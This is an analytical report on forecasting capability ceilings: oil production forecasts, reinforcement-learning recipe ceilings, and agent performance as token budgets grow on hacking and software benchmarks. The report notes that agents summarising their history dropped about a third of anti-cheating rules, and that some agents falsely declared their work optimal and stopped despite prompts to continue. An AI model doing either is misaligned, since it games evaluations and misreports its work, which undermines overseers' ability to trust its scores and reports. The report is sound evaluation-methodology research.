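US crude oil production averaged a record 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, or about 4,960 million barrels for the year, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026). The closest official category to fracked oil is "tight oil", which comes from shale and other dense rock. The EIA's July 2026 outlook puts tight oil production at 9.35 million barrels a day.

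| Production in 2025 (million barrels) | Modis's forecast | Official figure | Excess over forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracking (tight oil) | 2,037 | 3,410 | 67% |
| Conventional (all other oil) | 864 | 1,550 | 79% |
| Total | 2,900 | 4,960 | 71% |

The split between the first two rows is approximate, because Modis divided production by extraction technique and EIA counts tight oil by rock formation, but the total doesn't depend on the split. In March 2026, EIA (2026) changed which formations it includes, which added a net 0.2 million barrels a day, or about 70 million a year, to its 2025 estimate. That is far too little to explain the gap.

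The conventional forecast therefore missed too, but this doesn't show that its ceiling was wrong. The ±2.8% applied to more than a century of cumulative production, and one year's excess is small in comparison.

The fracking forecast is the more instructive failure because Modis already knew about the new technique and had given it its own curve. EIA attributes recent growth in oil production to gains in drilling productivity and efficiency, which let operators extract more oil per well. Production kept growing in 2025 even though the average price of US crude fell from $77 to $65 a barrel. So "fracking" was a set of techniques that people kept improving, but the second fit treated it as one fixed method. An evaluator who fits a single curve to "agents with tools" could make the same mistake.

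Ordinary improvements in drilling seem to have been enough to cause a deviation from Modis's curve, although he had argued that only unprecedented events, such as major wars or the mastery of nuclear fusion, could cause one. He had considered new technology, but argued that the data already reflected it because breakthroughs had occurred regularly throughout the period he studied.

Forecasts of world oil production have a similar record. Sandberg and colleagues describe repeated predictions since 1956 that production was about to peak. The forecasters had plenty of data and a good reason to expect a limit, since oil is finite, but production kept rising.

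### When data from one method do help

The Bayes factor is 1 only if the results under method 1 are equally likely whether or not someone will find a better method. That is a reasonable assumption for a list of scores. It can fail when the tester has evidence besides scores, or when the same thing limits both methods.

A tester usually also has transcripts of the failed attempts. Suppose many of them show the model making progress until it reaches a cap on the number of turns. That cap is easy to remove, so the transcripts make it more likely that a better method will beat the ceiling, even if the score curve looks like any other plateau. As an invented example, say this pattern appears in 60% of the tests where someone later beats the ceiling and in 20% of the others. Seeing it gives a Bayes factor of 3 and raises the probability that someone will beat the ceiling from a prior of 25% to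 50%. Not seeing it gives a factor of 0.5 and lowers the probability to about 14%. The reduction is modest because testers only recognise the kinds of failure they know how to fix.

Some abilities appear suddenly as models improve, with scores near chance until a certain point. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) tried to predict that point from models that hadn't yet reached it, by fine-tuning them on varying amounts of data for the task. On all four tasks, the predictions were accurate to within 0.1 nats of *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The untuned scores were flat, so they could not have shown this on their own. The experiment did not test how far a new technique could take an existing model, but it suggests that testers can learn more from a small trial of a second method than from extending a flat curve.

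#### Shared bottlenecks

Two methods share a bottleneck if the same shortage limits both. If a model doesn't know a fact and has no way of looking it up, then rewording the prompt and adding more attempts will both fail for that reason. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues represent bottlenecks as separate terms. Close to the best achievable performance, their formula reduces to

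$$y = a + \sum_t b_t x_t^{-c_t}$$

Each term is the error due to a shortage of one input, $x_t$. Increasing that input shrinks only its own term. By analogy, a new scaffold that only helps a model plan would not reduce any error due to missing knowledge. A tester who knew the size of that error could put an upper bound on what the scaffold could achieve.

There is some evidence of shared bottlenecks in training. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pretraining data and loss have similar capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. This suggests that results from one architecture can be informative about another.

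In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). They also compared two studies that shared some training data and tasks. Scores on a common-sense test rose steadily in one study but fluctuated in the other. The studies gave the models different numbers of answer choices, but they also differed in architecture and other details, so it isn't clear what caused the different results. All of these results compare different models, so they are only indirect evidence about new techniques applied to one model.

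Trying more methods can help show whether a limit lies in the model or in the method. Suppose three more methods all level off within two points of 42%. We would expect this if the limit were in the model. If each method had its own unrelated limit, each might have a 10% chance of landing there, and the chance of all three doing so would be 1 in 1,000. That would be strong evidence for a shared limit. But if one team built all three from similar parts, each might have had a 70% chance of landing there even without a limit in the model, and the Bayes factor would be only about 3.

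Even a real shared limit applies only to methods that don't remove the bottleneck. In Li and Shi's experiment, feedback from failed tests removed the limit on repeated sampling.

#### How much a correlation is worth

If two methods share part of a bottleneck, their ceilings will be correlated, and measuring $A_1$ will tell us something about $A_2$. Suppose that before any testing, our uncertainty about each ceiling follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the correlation between them is $\rho$. If the data leave a standard error of $s$ on $A_1$, the variance that remains on $A_2$ is

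$$\text{Var}(A_2 \mid D_1) = \sigma^2 (1 - \rho^2) + \rho^2 s^2$$

More data from method 1 can shrink only the $\rho^2 s^2$ term. With $\sigma = 0.20$ and a strong correlation of $\rho = 0.8$, reducing $s$ to 0.02 takes about 600 attempts on the plateau and lowers the standard deviation of $A_2$ from 0.20 to 0.121. Another 60,000 attempts would reduce $s$ to 0.002 but lower the standard deviation of $A_2$ only to 0.120. If method 2 is already available, 600 attempts on its plateau would bring that standard deviation below 0.02.

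## Saturating fits to reinforcement learning runs

Reinforcement learning offers the best controlled evidence on these arguments, because researchers can train copies of one model with different methods and fit a curve to each run. Language models usually train on mathematics or programming problems, and a program checks their answers before each update to the weights. The *recipe* is the full set of training choices, such as the update formula, the number of attempts per problem and the numerical precision. In this report's earlier terms, the recipe is the method and training compute is the effort.

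Reinforcement learning runs count as further training, and they can use much less compute than the initial training. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), or 3.75% of the compute for its initial training.

### A forecast that held

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in their study. In most runs, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 math problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and measured the pass rate on them every 100 updates. The pass rate is the average share of correct answers over 16 attempts per problem. They then fitted their sigmoid to pass rate against GPU-hours, usually leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise too fast to follow the curve.

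For the largest run, they fitted a sigmoid to the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours and kept training to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the extrapolated curve, which had a ceiling of 64.5%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours gave the same ceiling. With a power law, the same change in starting point moved the ceiling from 100% to 74%, so the sigmoid was the better choice here.

Still, the forecast was easier than a doubling of compute makes it sound. The published parameters show how much of the fitted gain each run had already achieved when the fitting data ended:

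| Run | Fit ends (GPU-hours) | Run ends (GPU-hours) | Share of gain at end of fit | Share of gain at end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, large batches | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| 8B model, standard batches | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
| Llama-4 Scout, a larger model | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |

In the largest run, the curve had at most 3 points left to rise between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, so a forecast of no further change would have been off by about that much. All three fits used data from well past the inflection point, where a sigmoid's ceiling is easiest to estimate. Khatri and colleagues also searched only for ceilings between 45% and 80%, which ruled out the largest errors in advance.

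The forecasts held for stable recipes. One popular recipe, GRPO, broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more and more responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer. A sigmoid that levels off cannot represent a decline, so a fit to the early part of that run would have overestimated later performance.

### Changes that moved the ceiling

The largest jump with published figures came from a change in numerical precision. During training, one copy of the model writes attempts and another learns from them. The two copies run on different software and assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update formula uses the ratio of these probabilities, so small mismatches distort what the model learns. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both copies, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%.

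The ceiling also depended on the *loss function*, the formula that turns rewards into updates. With DAPO, a widely used loss function, the model stops learning from a token once its probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction. CISPO caps the token's weight instead, so the model keeps learning from it. CISPO and a third loss function, GSPO, had much higher ceilings than DAPO. Loosening DAPO's cutoff raised its ceiling at first, then lowered it.

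Other changes mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Three ways of rescaling the rewards gave similar results, for example. A streaming setup called PipelineRL, which sends each new version of the model straight to the copies writing attempts, reached a similar ceiling to the standard setup with much less compute. (The boundary is not sharp. An appendix to the same paper counts PipelineRL among the few choices that do shift the ceiling.)

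Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time and ran each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All of the ceilings were within 2 points of each other, even when they removed the precision fix or replaced CISPO with DAPO. The precision fix had raised the ceiling by 9 points in one recipe but barely changed it in ScaleRL, though it helped again when they applied ScaleRL to the larger Scout model. A tester can't assume that the gains from separate techniques add up, or that a technique that failed to help once will never help.

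Two further changes raised ScaleRL's ceiling on the 8B model from 61% to 64.5%: using 2,048 attempts per update instead of 768, and allowing responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. Both slowed early progress. According to the fitted curves, the standard run had made 70% of its eventual gain by 4,000 GPU-hours, while the long-response run had made only 12%.

### Why the 52% fit could not show 61%

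Every score from the original recipe came from training with the mismatched probabilities. As with any data from a single method, those scores would have been the same whether or not anyone later changed the last layer's precision.

The 9-point difference is also large compared with the error in a fit. In three repeats of ScaleRL, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 1.5 points, and Khatri and colleagues adopted a margin of 2 points. Across the recipes they tried on the 8B model, fitted ceilings ranged from 52% or lower to 64.5%. A margin based on repeats of one recipe is therefore far too narrow to cover the fitted ceilings of other recipes on the same starting model.

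The 52% ceiling is extrapolated from a short run, because the original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours and might never have reached that level. The 2-point margin comes from a more stable recipe and may be too small for this one, but a 9-point gap would remain even if the margin were twice as wide.

The pass rates followed an ordinary-looking curve, and nothing in them pointed to the last layer. The company MiniMax had traced the mismatch there by looking at token probabilities rather than scores. This makes it harder to dismiss the precision problem as a bug that a competent team would have fixed before measuring any ceiling.

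### Forecasts on other benchmarks

Khatri and colleagues based their main forecasts on held-out problems from the training set. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* tested whether such forecasts also work on separate benchmarks. Its researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, in two runs, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 updates and then continued training to update 350, nearly doubling the compute.

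They compared the sigmoid with a log-linear curve, which gains the same number of points each time compute grows by a given factor and never levels off. Over the first 200 updates the two curves were often almost indistinguishable, so the early data did not show which run would slow down. Afterwards, the mathematics-only run followed the log-linear curve more closely, while the mixed run levelled off and followed the sigmoid on most benchmarks.

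Forecasts for mathematics benchmarks and for the average score were reliable up to twice the compute. Those for coding and planning were not, which the paper attributes to noisy training. The fitted ceilings are also hard to take at face value:

| Training problems | Benchmark | Score at update 200 | Ceiling fitted to GPU-hours | Ceiling fitted to updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
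| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench (coding) | 35.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics | ACPBench (planning) | 66.1% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Mathematics and coding | AIME 2024 | 46.2% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics and coding | LiveCodeBench | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |
| Mathematics and coding | ACPBench | 72.1% | 76.2% | 74.0% |

On LiveCodeBench, the fitted ceiling for the mathematics-only run is just the highest value the fit allowed. For the mixed run, the ceiling is 48.5% when effort is measured in GPU-hours and 38% when it is measured in updates. Both fits use the same scores, and the two measures differ mainly because later updates took longer. A 10-point change from switching measures suggests that the data barely constrain the ceiling.

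Another recipe change, adding the coding problems, raised the fitted ceiling on AIME, a mathematics competition, by about 10 points when compute was measured in GPU-hours (see the AIME rows). There were about a tenth as many coding problems as mathematics problems.

The study also offers a theoretical reason why both curves fit so well. In its simplified model, training makes the language model more likely to choose strategies that work. Over a short enough stretch of training, the result is closely approximated by both a sigmoid, which has a ceiling, and a log-linear curve, which has none. The paper warns that its fitted ceilings do not establish long-run limits.

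### Restarting a stalled run

The experiments so far compare separate runs, but a team at NVIDIA changed the recipe partway through a run that seemed to have stalled. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had used ProRL v2, their recipe for unusually long training, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 3,000 updates on mathematics, code and other tasks. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training from the resulting weights in two ways, with 16 attempts per problem as before or with 512.

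They expected more attempts to help for two reasons. First, the recipe discards any problem on which all attempts succeed or all fail, because the model learns from differences between attempts. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 15% with 16 attempts and 99% with 512. In practice, the share of attempts usable for training rose from 41% to 62%.

The second reason comes from a mathematical analysis of a single, simplified update. The tokens the model samples always shift probability towards correct answers, but the effect on unsampled tokens can be positive or negative. For a token with probability $p$, the expected size of the unsampled effect is proportional to $p^2(1-p)^N$, where $N$ is the number of attempts, so it shrinks as $N$ grows.

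The table combines results from the paper with a longer run in NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*. Hours are training time on 64 GPUs after update 3,000.

| Attempts per problem | Updates | Hours | Math | Code | Reasoning Gym (puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 | – | 60.14 | 51.43 | 59.06 |
| 16 | 3,000 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
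| 16 | 3,225 | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 3,535 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 3,134 | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 | 3,191 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |
| 512 | 3,419 | 394 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

After 123 hours, the run with 512 attempts had passed the old recipe's 134-hour scores on all three measures. It kept improving, and its final code score was 4.6 points above the starting point. Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from too little exploration, not from a fundamental limit of reinforcement learning.

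However, the new recipe's advantage at equal compute was small. After about 140 hours, its average score across more than 10,000 individual problem results was 0.33 percentage points higher. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 6.5 \times 10^{-7}$), but on a few benchmarks neither recipe made consistent progress. The largest gains came after 394 hours and can't be compared with the old recipe, whose run had stopped at 134 hours.

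#### Had the first run really levelled off?

The ProRL team's own figures leave room for doubt that the run had saturated, though nobody seems to have publicly disputed it. Between updates 2,000 and 3,000, the maths score rose by 1.55 points. Over the next 225 updates it rose by 0.39, a slightly faster rate, and the puzzle and code scores also sped up. The evidence for a plateau therefore comes mostly from the final 310 updates, when maths was flat, puzzles fell by 0.65 and code rose by 0.48, and changes this small are hard to judge from one run.

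Both continued runs also allowed longer responses, raising the limit on total context from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens. The longer responses may explain the burst of progress after update 3,000, and if so, the original recipe might really have been close to its limit. Before BroRL, NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* had described the gains from more than 3,000 updates as sustained. BroRL is good evidence that changing the recipe helped a slowing run, but weaker evidence that the change overcame an established limit.

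#### Wider exploration or larger batches?

It is also unclear which part of the change helped. Liu and colleagues raised attempts per problem from 16 to 512 and cut problems per update from 512 to 128, so total attempts per update rose eightfold, from 8,192 to 65,536. Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches raised the ceiling, but that varying attempts per problem between 8 and 32 made little difference at a fixed batch size. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, likewise found similar learning curves with 8 and 16 attempts per problem at equal batch sizes. Neither study tested anywhere near 512 attempts per problem, and Liu and colleagues tried no value between 16 and 512, so exploration from the extra attempts could still matter at that scale.

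More exploration does not always raise a plateau. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can decline to act, doubled the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 16, made the attempts more varied and trained for 250 iterations instead of 150. The share of problems whose attempts showed no difference to learn from fell from about 15 in 16 to 3 in 16, but performance on held-out data stayed in the same range, so the plateau probably had a cause other than too little exploration.

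Extra attempts also eventually stop helping. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute budget and then saturates.

### Comparing recipes and planning compute

The fits were still reasonable for Khatri and colleagues' purpose, which was to find out which recipes were worth scaling up. Ranking recipes by their early scores would have favoured short responses and small batches, which did better at first and worse later. Fitting curves to runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours let them compare options using a sixth or less of the compute of a 100,000 GPU-hour run.

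The fits also help a team decide when to stop training. According to the fitted curve for the largest run, the 8B model reaches 90% of its total gain at about 40,000 GPU-hours and 99% at about 163,000. Going from 90% to 99% would therefore take about 123,000 more GPU-hours, roughly three times as many as the first 90%, for at most 6 more points. A team might do better to spend that compute on the larger Scout model, which outperformed the 8B model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

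## Plateaus in agent performance as token budgets grow

A tester can also let a model work for longer without changing its weights, as evaluators of *agents* often do. An agent is a model that a scaffold runs in a loop. The model takes an action, such as typing a command, reads the result and acts again. Until late 2025, evaluators had good reason to keep such runs short, because a bigger token budget mostly raised the cost without improving performance. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, many models' performance levelled off quickly because they lost track of their progress, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks.

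AISI and the security company Irregular found that agent performance on cyber tasks no longer plateaued at the usual token budgets. Each ran models released by the end of November 2025 on a subset of its private hacking tests, allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and up to 1,000 turns at Irregular. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is usual in the field. About 8% of AISI's tasks were unsolved with a budget of 10 million tokens but solved with 50 million.

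Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a safety threshold. That is only about 5 points per doubling, so a tester who doubled the budget once would see a small gain and might well stop there.

The expense comes from repeating many tasks many times, since a single attempt at the 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular proposes choosing a budget by its cost per success, which falls as the budget grows and then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. But the budget with the lowest cost per success can be far below the one that shows what a model can do. If the model in AISI's example gains steadily with each doubling of the budget,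 its cost per success is lowest at about 3 million tokens, where it solves only 8% of the tasks.

### Why long runs stall

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. The scaffold usually sends the whole history back to the model at every turn, and that text usually counts toward the token budget each time. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its history per turn and has a 200,000-token window. The window fills after 100 turns, when the agent has used about 10 million tokens in total. If the scaffold can't free any space, the run ends there, and the returns curve is flat beyond 10 million tokens, however capable the model is.

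Performance often declines well before the context window is full, a problem called *context rot*. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the decline as sharp. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) measured five models in four domains and found that accuracy usually rose with the length of the history at first, then levelled off or fell. Agents failed some tasks at long budgets that they had solved at short ones, partly because the accumulated history interfered with their reasoning and partly by chance, since every budget used a fresh run. McFadyen and colleagues' cumulative curves keep an agent's best answer so far, so the same losses would look like a plateau there.

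Some agents stop trying. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes agents that were optimising a program for graphics processors. They repeatedly declared their work optimal and waited, despite prompts to continue and several restarts. Each restarted agent resumed the same conversation in which it had decided to stop, so it mostly used further tokens to repeat that decision. A new session without the old conversation would at least not start from that decision.

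### What context compaction adds and loses

*Context compaction* replaces the earlier turns with a summary, which the model usually writes itself. Suppose the scaffold in the example above compacts the history to 5,000 tokens whenever it reaches 130,000. A budget of 50 million tokens then allows about 740 turns, whereas the agent without compaction had to stop at 100. Compaction therefore removes the hard limit set by the window and can clear out some stale text. It does not make the model better at planning or recovering from errors, and the summary may leave out something important.

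*CompAct-Bench* (2026), from researchers at Fudan University, Tencent and Tsinghua University, measures how much is lost when a model summarises an agent's history. It uses tasks that an agent had solved in all three trial runs. Twelve leading models each summarised the history partway through, and one fixed model then continued from each summary with a limited number of actions. The fixed model finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser. It repeated work until it ran out of actions when summaries left things out, and often stopped too early when they presented tentative findings as firm conclusions.

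Some of the drop may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing all three trial runs, and it will still fail 20% of the time afterwards. But selection alone can't easily explain a fall to 57%.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found milder effects when it compared five compaction strategies in one scaffold, using three models on three long-horizon benchmarks. How early compaction began made no measurable difference for the two models with million-token windows. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the smallest window, did clearly worse on one benchmark when compaction began early, and less clearly worse on a second. No strategy beat the scaffold's default, in which the model summarises its own history, and some models scored up to 20 points lower with strategies that discarded more text.

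On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the first summary also dropped, on average, about a third of the task's rules against cheating, and later summaries dropped more. Evaluators may therefore need to check that an agent with a high score on a long run was still following the rules when it earned that score.

Models can also learn to compact. *CompactionRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward both a model's actions and its summaries when the task eventually succeeded. Scores rose on two programming benchmarks with the window size held fixed, but the gains did not consistently carry over to runs without compaction. The benefit of compaction thus depends partly on how a developer trained the model, which makes it hard to tell whether a longer productive run is due to the scaffold or the model.

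AISI acknowledges that it could not work out how much of the improvement came from the scaffold rather than the models. Older models also gained from the larger budgets, so the usual limits had understated their capabilities too. But newer models gained more in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that part of the improvement came from the models. To separate the two effects, testers would have to run old and new models at 50 million tokens both with and without compaction. AISI also warns that its samples were too small for precise success rates and that results may differ in other domains.

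### Seven benchmarks under one protocol

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond hacking. Their main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six used the same simple scaffold, which compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts, the model received feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

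The five main benchmarks cover command-line work (TerminalBench), software repair (SWE-Bench Pro), mathematics (FrontierMath), academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and medical advice (HealthBench). McFadyen and colleagues added existing results from two cyber tests: 71 short hacking tasks, run on ten models with a cap of 50 million tokens, and The Last Ones, run on five models with a cap of 100 million. In both tests, models were always told when they had succeeded.

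For each main benchmark, they compared the score at the largest budget typical of published evaluations with the score at their own cap. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
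| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's small raw gain is weak evidence of saturation because its token budget grew by only 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, its scores rose almost as fast as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the cap. HealthBench scores barely changed although the budget grew 625-fold, so it has by far the clearest plateau of the five benchmarks.

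The ± figures seem to describe the spread across models. If so, some models gained very little on FrontierMath while others gained 20 points or more. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. But with only 12 problems, one or two can change a model's curve.

#### Two figures for the same software benchmarks

AISI's July 2026 summary of this work reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, while the paper reports gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points, mainly because they start from different token budgets. The summary measures the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The paper starts at 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, and by then the models had already made most of their gains.

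Either starting point is defensible because published limits vary widely. TerminalBench allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task, and SWE-Bench Pro evaluations allow between 50 and 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert these limits to tokens, and got 0.9 to 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. They found that 42 of 61 published sources (69%) on the benchmarks they studied did not state a token budget. METR (2026) accepts a single score where a larger budget would hardly change it, but a tester can only establish that by measuring scores at several budgets.

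#### Runs that ended before the budget did

Many runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended before 30 million tokens, so the flat stretch doesn't mean that agents kept working that long without success. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run early if a separate model judged that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer three or more times in a row. When agents received feedback, 68.7% of runs ended with a correct answer and 31.0% with repeated answers. Only 0.3% ran out of tokens, so a higher cap could have changed the outcome of only those runs.

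On TerminalBench, 13.2% of the runs with feedback used their entire token budget, which fits that benchmark's steeper curve. Feedback had its largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points when agents learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they did not. This is presumably because agents told that they are wrong have a reason to keep looking.

Dividing the same tokens among several attempts gives another way to examine a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded:

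| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |

(HealthBench gives partial credit, so here a task counts as solved if its score reached the median across all attempts.)

HealthBench had the flattest curve and gained 28 points from fresh starts. The gain shows that the models could produce better answers than their long runs contained, although patients could not pick out the best of ten answers. SWE-Bench Pro gained less than 3 points, which makes its plateau more convincing. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, because some solutions need a long uninterrupted run.

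### From two hours to fourteen

The token budget matters even more when testers convert scores into a time horizon. In its July summary, AISI estimated the length of cyber task that models complete 80% of the time, counting any attempt that had not succeeded within the budget as a failure. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. For another recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. A twentyfold increase in tokens made the horizon six or seven times as long. AISI had used the 2.5-million-token cap in earlier research. The choice of cap also affects trends fitted across model releases.

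Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt with the time the task takes a skilled person. Tasks that take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a cap of 10 million would have recorded no completions.

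Much of the increase in these budgets comes from the size of the tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. Models are completing tasks that would also cost more to give to a person, and they may be spending a larger fraction of that human cost on each task. At $150 an hour, 14 hours of skilled work costs $2,100. Even AISI's most expensive run at 50 million tokens cost less than 3% of that.

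### Scaling past the training maximum

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) suggests why older models levelled off and newer ones did not. During reinforcement learning, a model spends up to some maximum amount of compute on each task, such as 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Some models improve with extra compute only up to that maximum, while others keep improving beyond it, which Tillman calls *compute extrapolation*. He thinks OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 improved only up to the maximum, and that developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before his November 2026 essay, perhaps only in some domains. AISI saw the change in cyber tasks around that time.

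A single unusually long training task would distort the maximum, so Tillman uses a threshold $N$ chosen so that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used at most $N$ each. He then describes extrapolation by its ceiling, the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising, and by its slope $p$. Let $f$ be a curve fitted to performance below $N$. At a larger amount of compute $C$, the slope is the value of $p$ for which

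$$y(C) = f(N) + p\,[f(C) - f(N)]$$

where $y(C)$ is the measured performance. Suppose a model scores 50% at $N$, and the fitted curve gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. At $100N$ the curve predicts 70%. If the model actually scores 60%, then $p$ is 0.5, and if it still scores 50%, $p$ is zero.

$p$ can't be estimated from measurements below $N$, so a fit to a rising curve will overestimate the performance of a model that cannot extrapolate. Outside testers also can't tell how close they are to the change, because developers don't usually publish how much compute they spent per training task.

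If Tillman is right, a plateau near $N$ comes from how the developer trained the model, and more tokens of the same kind will not raise it. But he expects better context management and teams of agents to raise both the ceiling and the slope. He also expects higher ceilings on tasks where a model can recognise partial progress, such as mathematics and hacking. This fits AISI's observation that extra tokens helped most where agents could check their own work.

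### Plateaus that held

Some plateaus persisted at much larger budgets. METR (2026) measured the time horizon of Opus 4.5 on software tasks, using Anthropic's coding scaffold, Claude Code. The curve had not clearly flattened at 8 million tokens, so METR raised the budget to 32 million, and the estimate barely changed. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the same model was still improving at 50 million tokens. The weights were the same in both tests, but the scaffolds differed, and in AISI's test the model was told when it had succeeded. The difference in results could therefore come from the tasks or from the protocol. A tester can't assume that Opus 4.5 will level off at 8 million tokens on other tests because it did on METR's.

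Changing the scaffold made no clear difference either. METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with the products Anthropic and OpenAI built for their models. When METR resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Code beat its simple loop for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, effectively a tie. Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5% of samples. METR thought small changes, such as prompts telling the agent not to give up early, might still bring moderate gains.

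The most informative case is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because OpenAI trained it to work across several context windows by compaction. OpenAI used compaction in all of its published benchmarks for the model. METR gave the model 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had allowed any model, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction seemed to do worse than METR's usual one, and the estimate fell below an hour with the Codex scaffold.

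These comparisons were rough because METR could not run the alternative scaffolds on exactly the same tasks and had put much less work into the compaction scaffold than into its usual one. The usual scaffold also used more tokens per action with this model than with earlier ones, so 32 million tokens covered fewer actions. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that every plateau on a long task comes from a full context window.

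Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, sees a general pattern in such results, in which agents can either do a task more cheaply than a person or can't do it at all, with few tasks in between. On that view, extra spending soon stops helping. METR (2026) looked for such a plateau in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It gave six agents the best program as of March 2026 and let them spend money improving it, in some cases more than $10,000.

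Repeat measurements showed that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made no real improvement. Their curves had risen only because training times vary by chance and the curves recorded the best result so far. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports real improvements of about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Opus 4.8. METR estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, so beyond roughly $3,000 of spending, human labour was better value than even the best agent.

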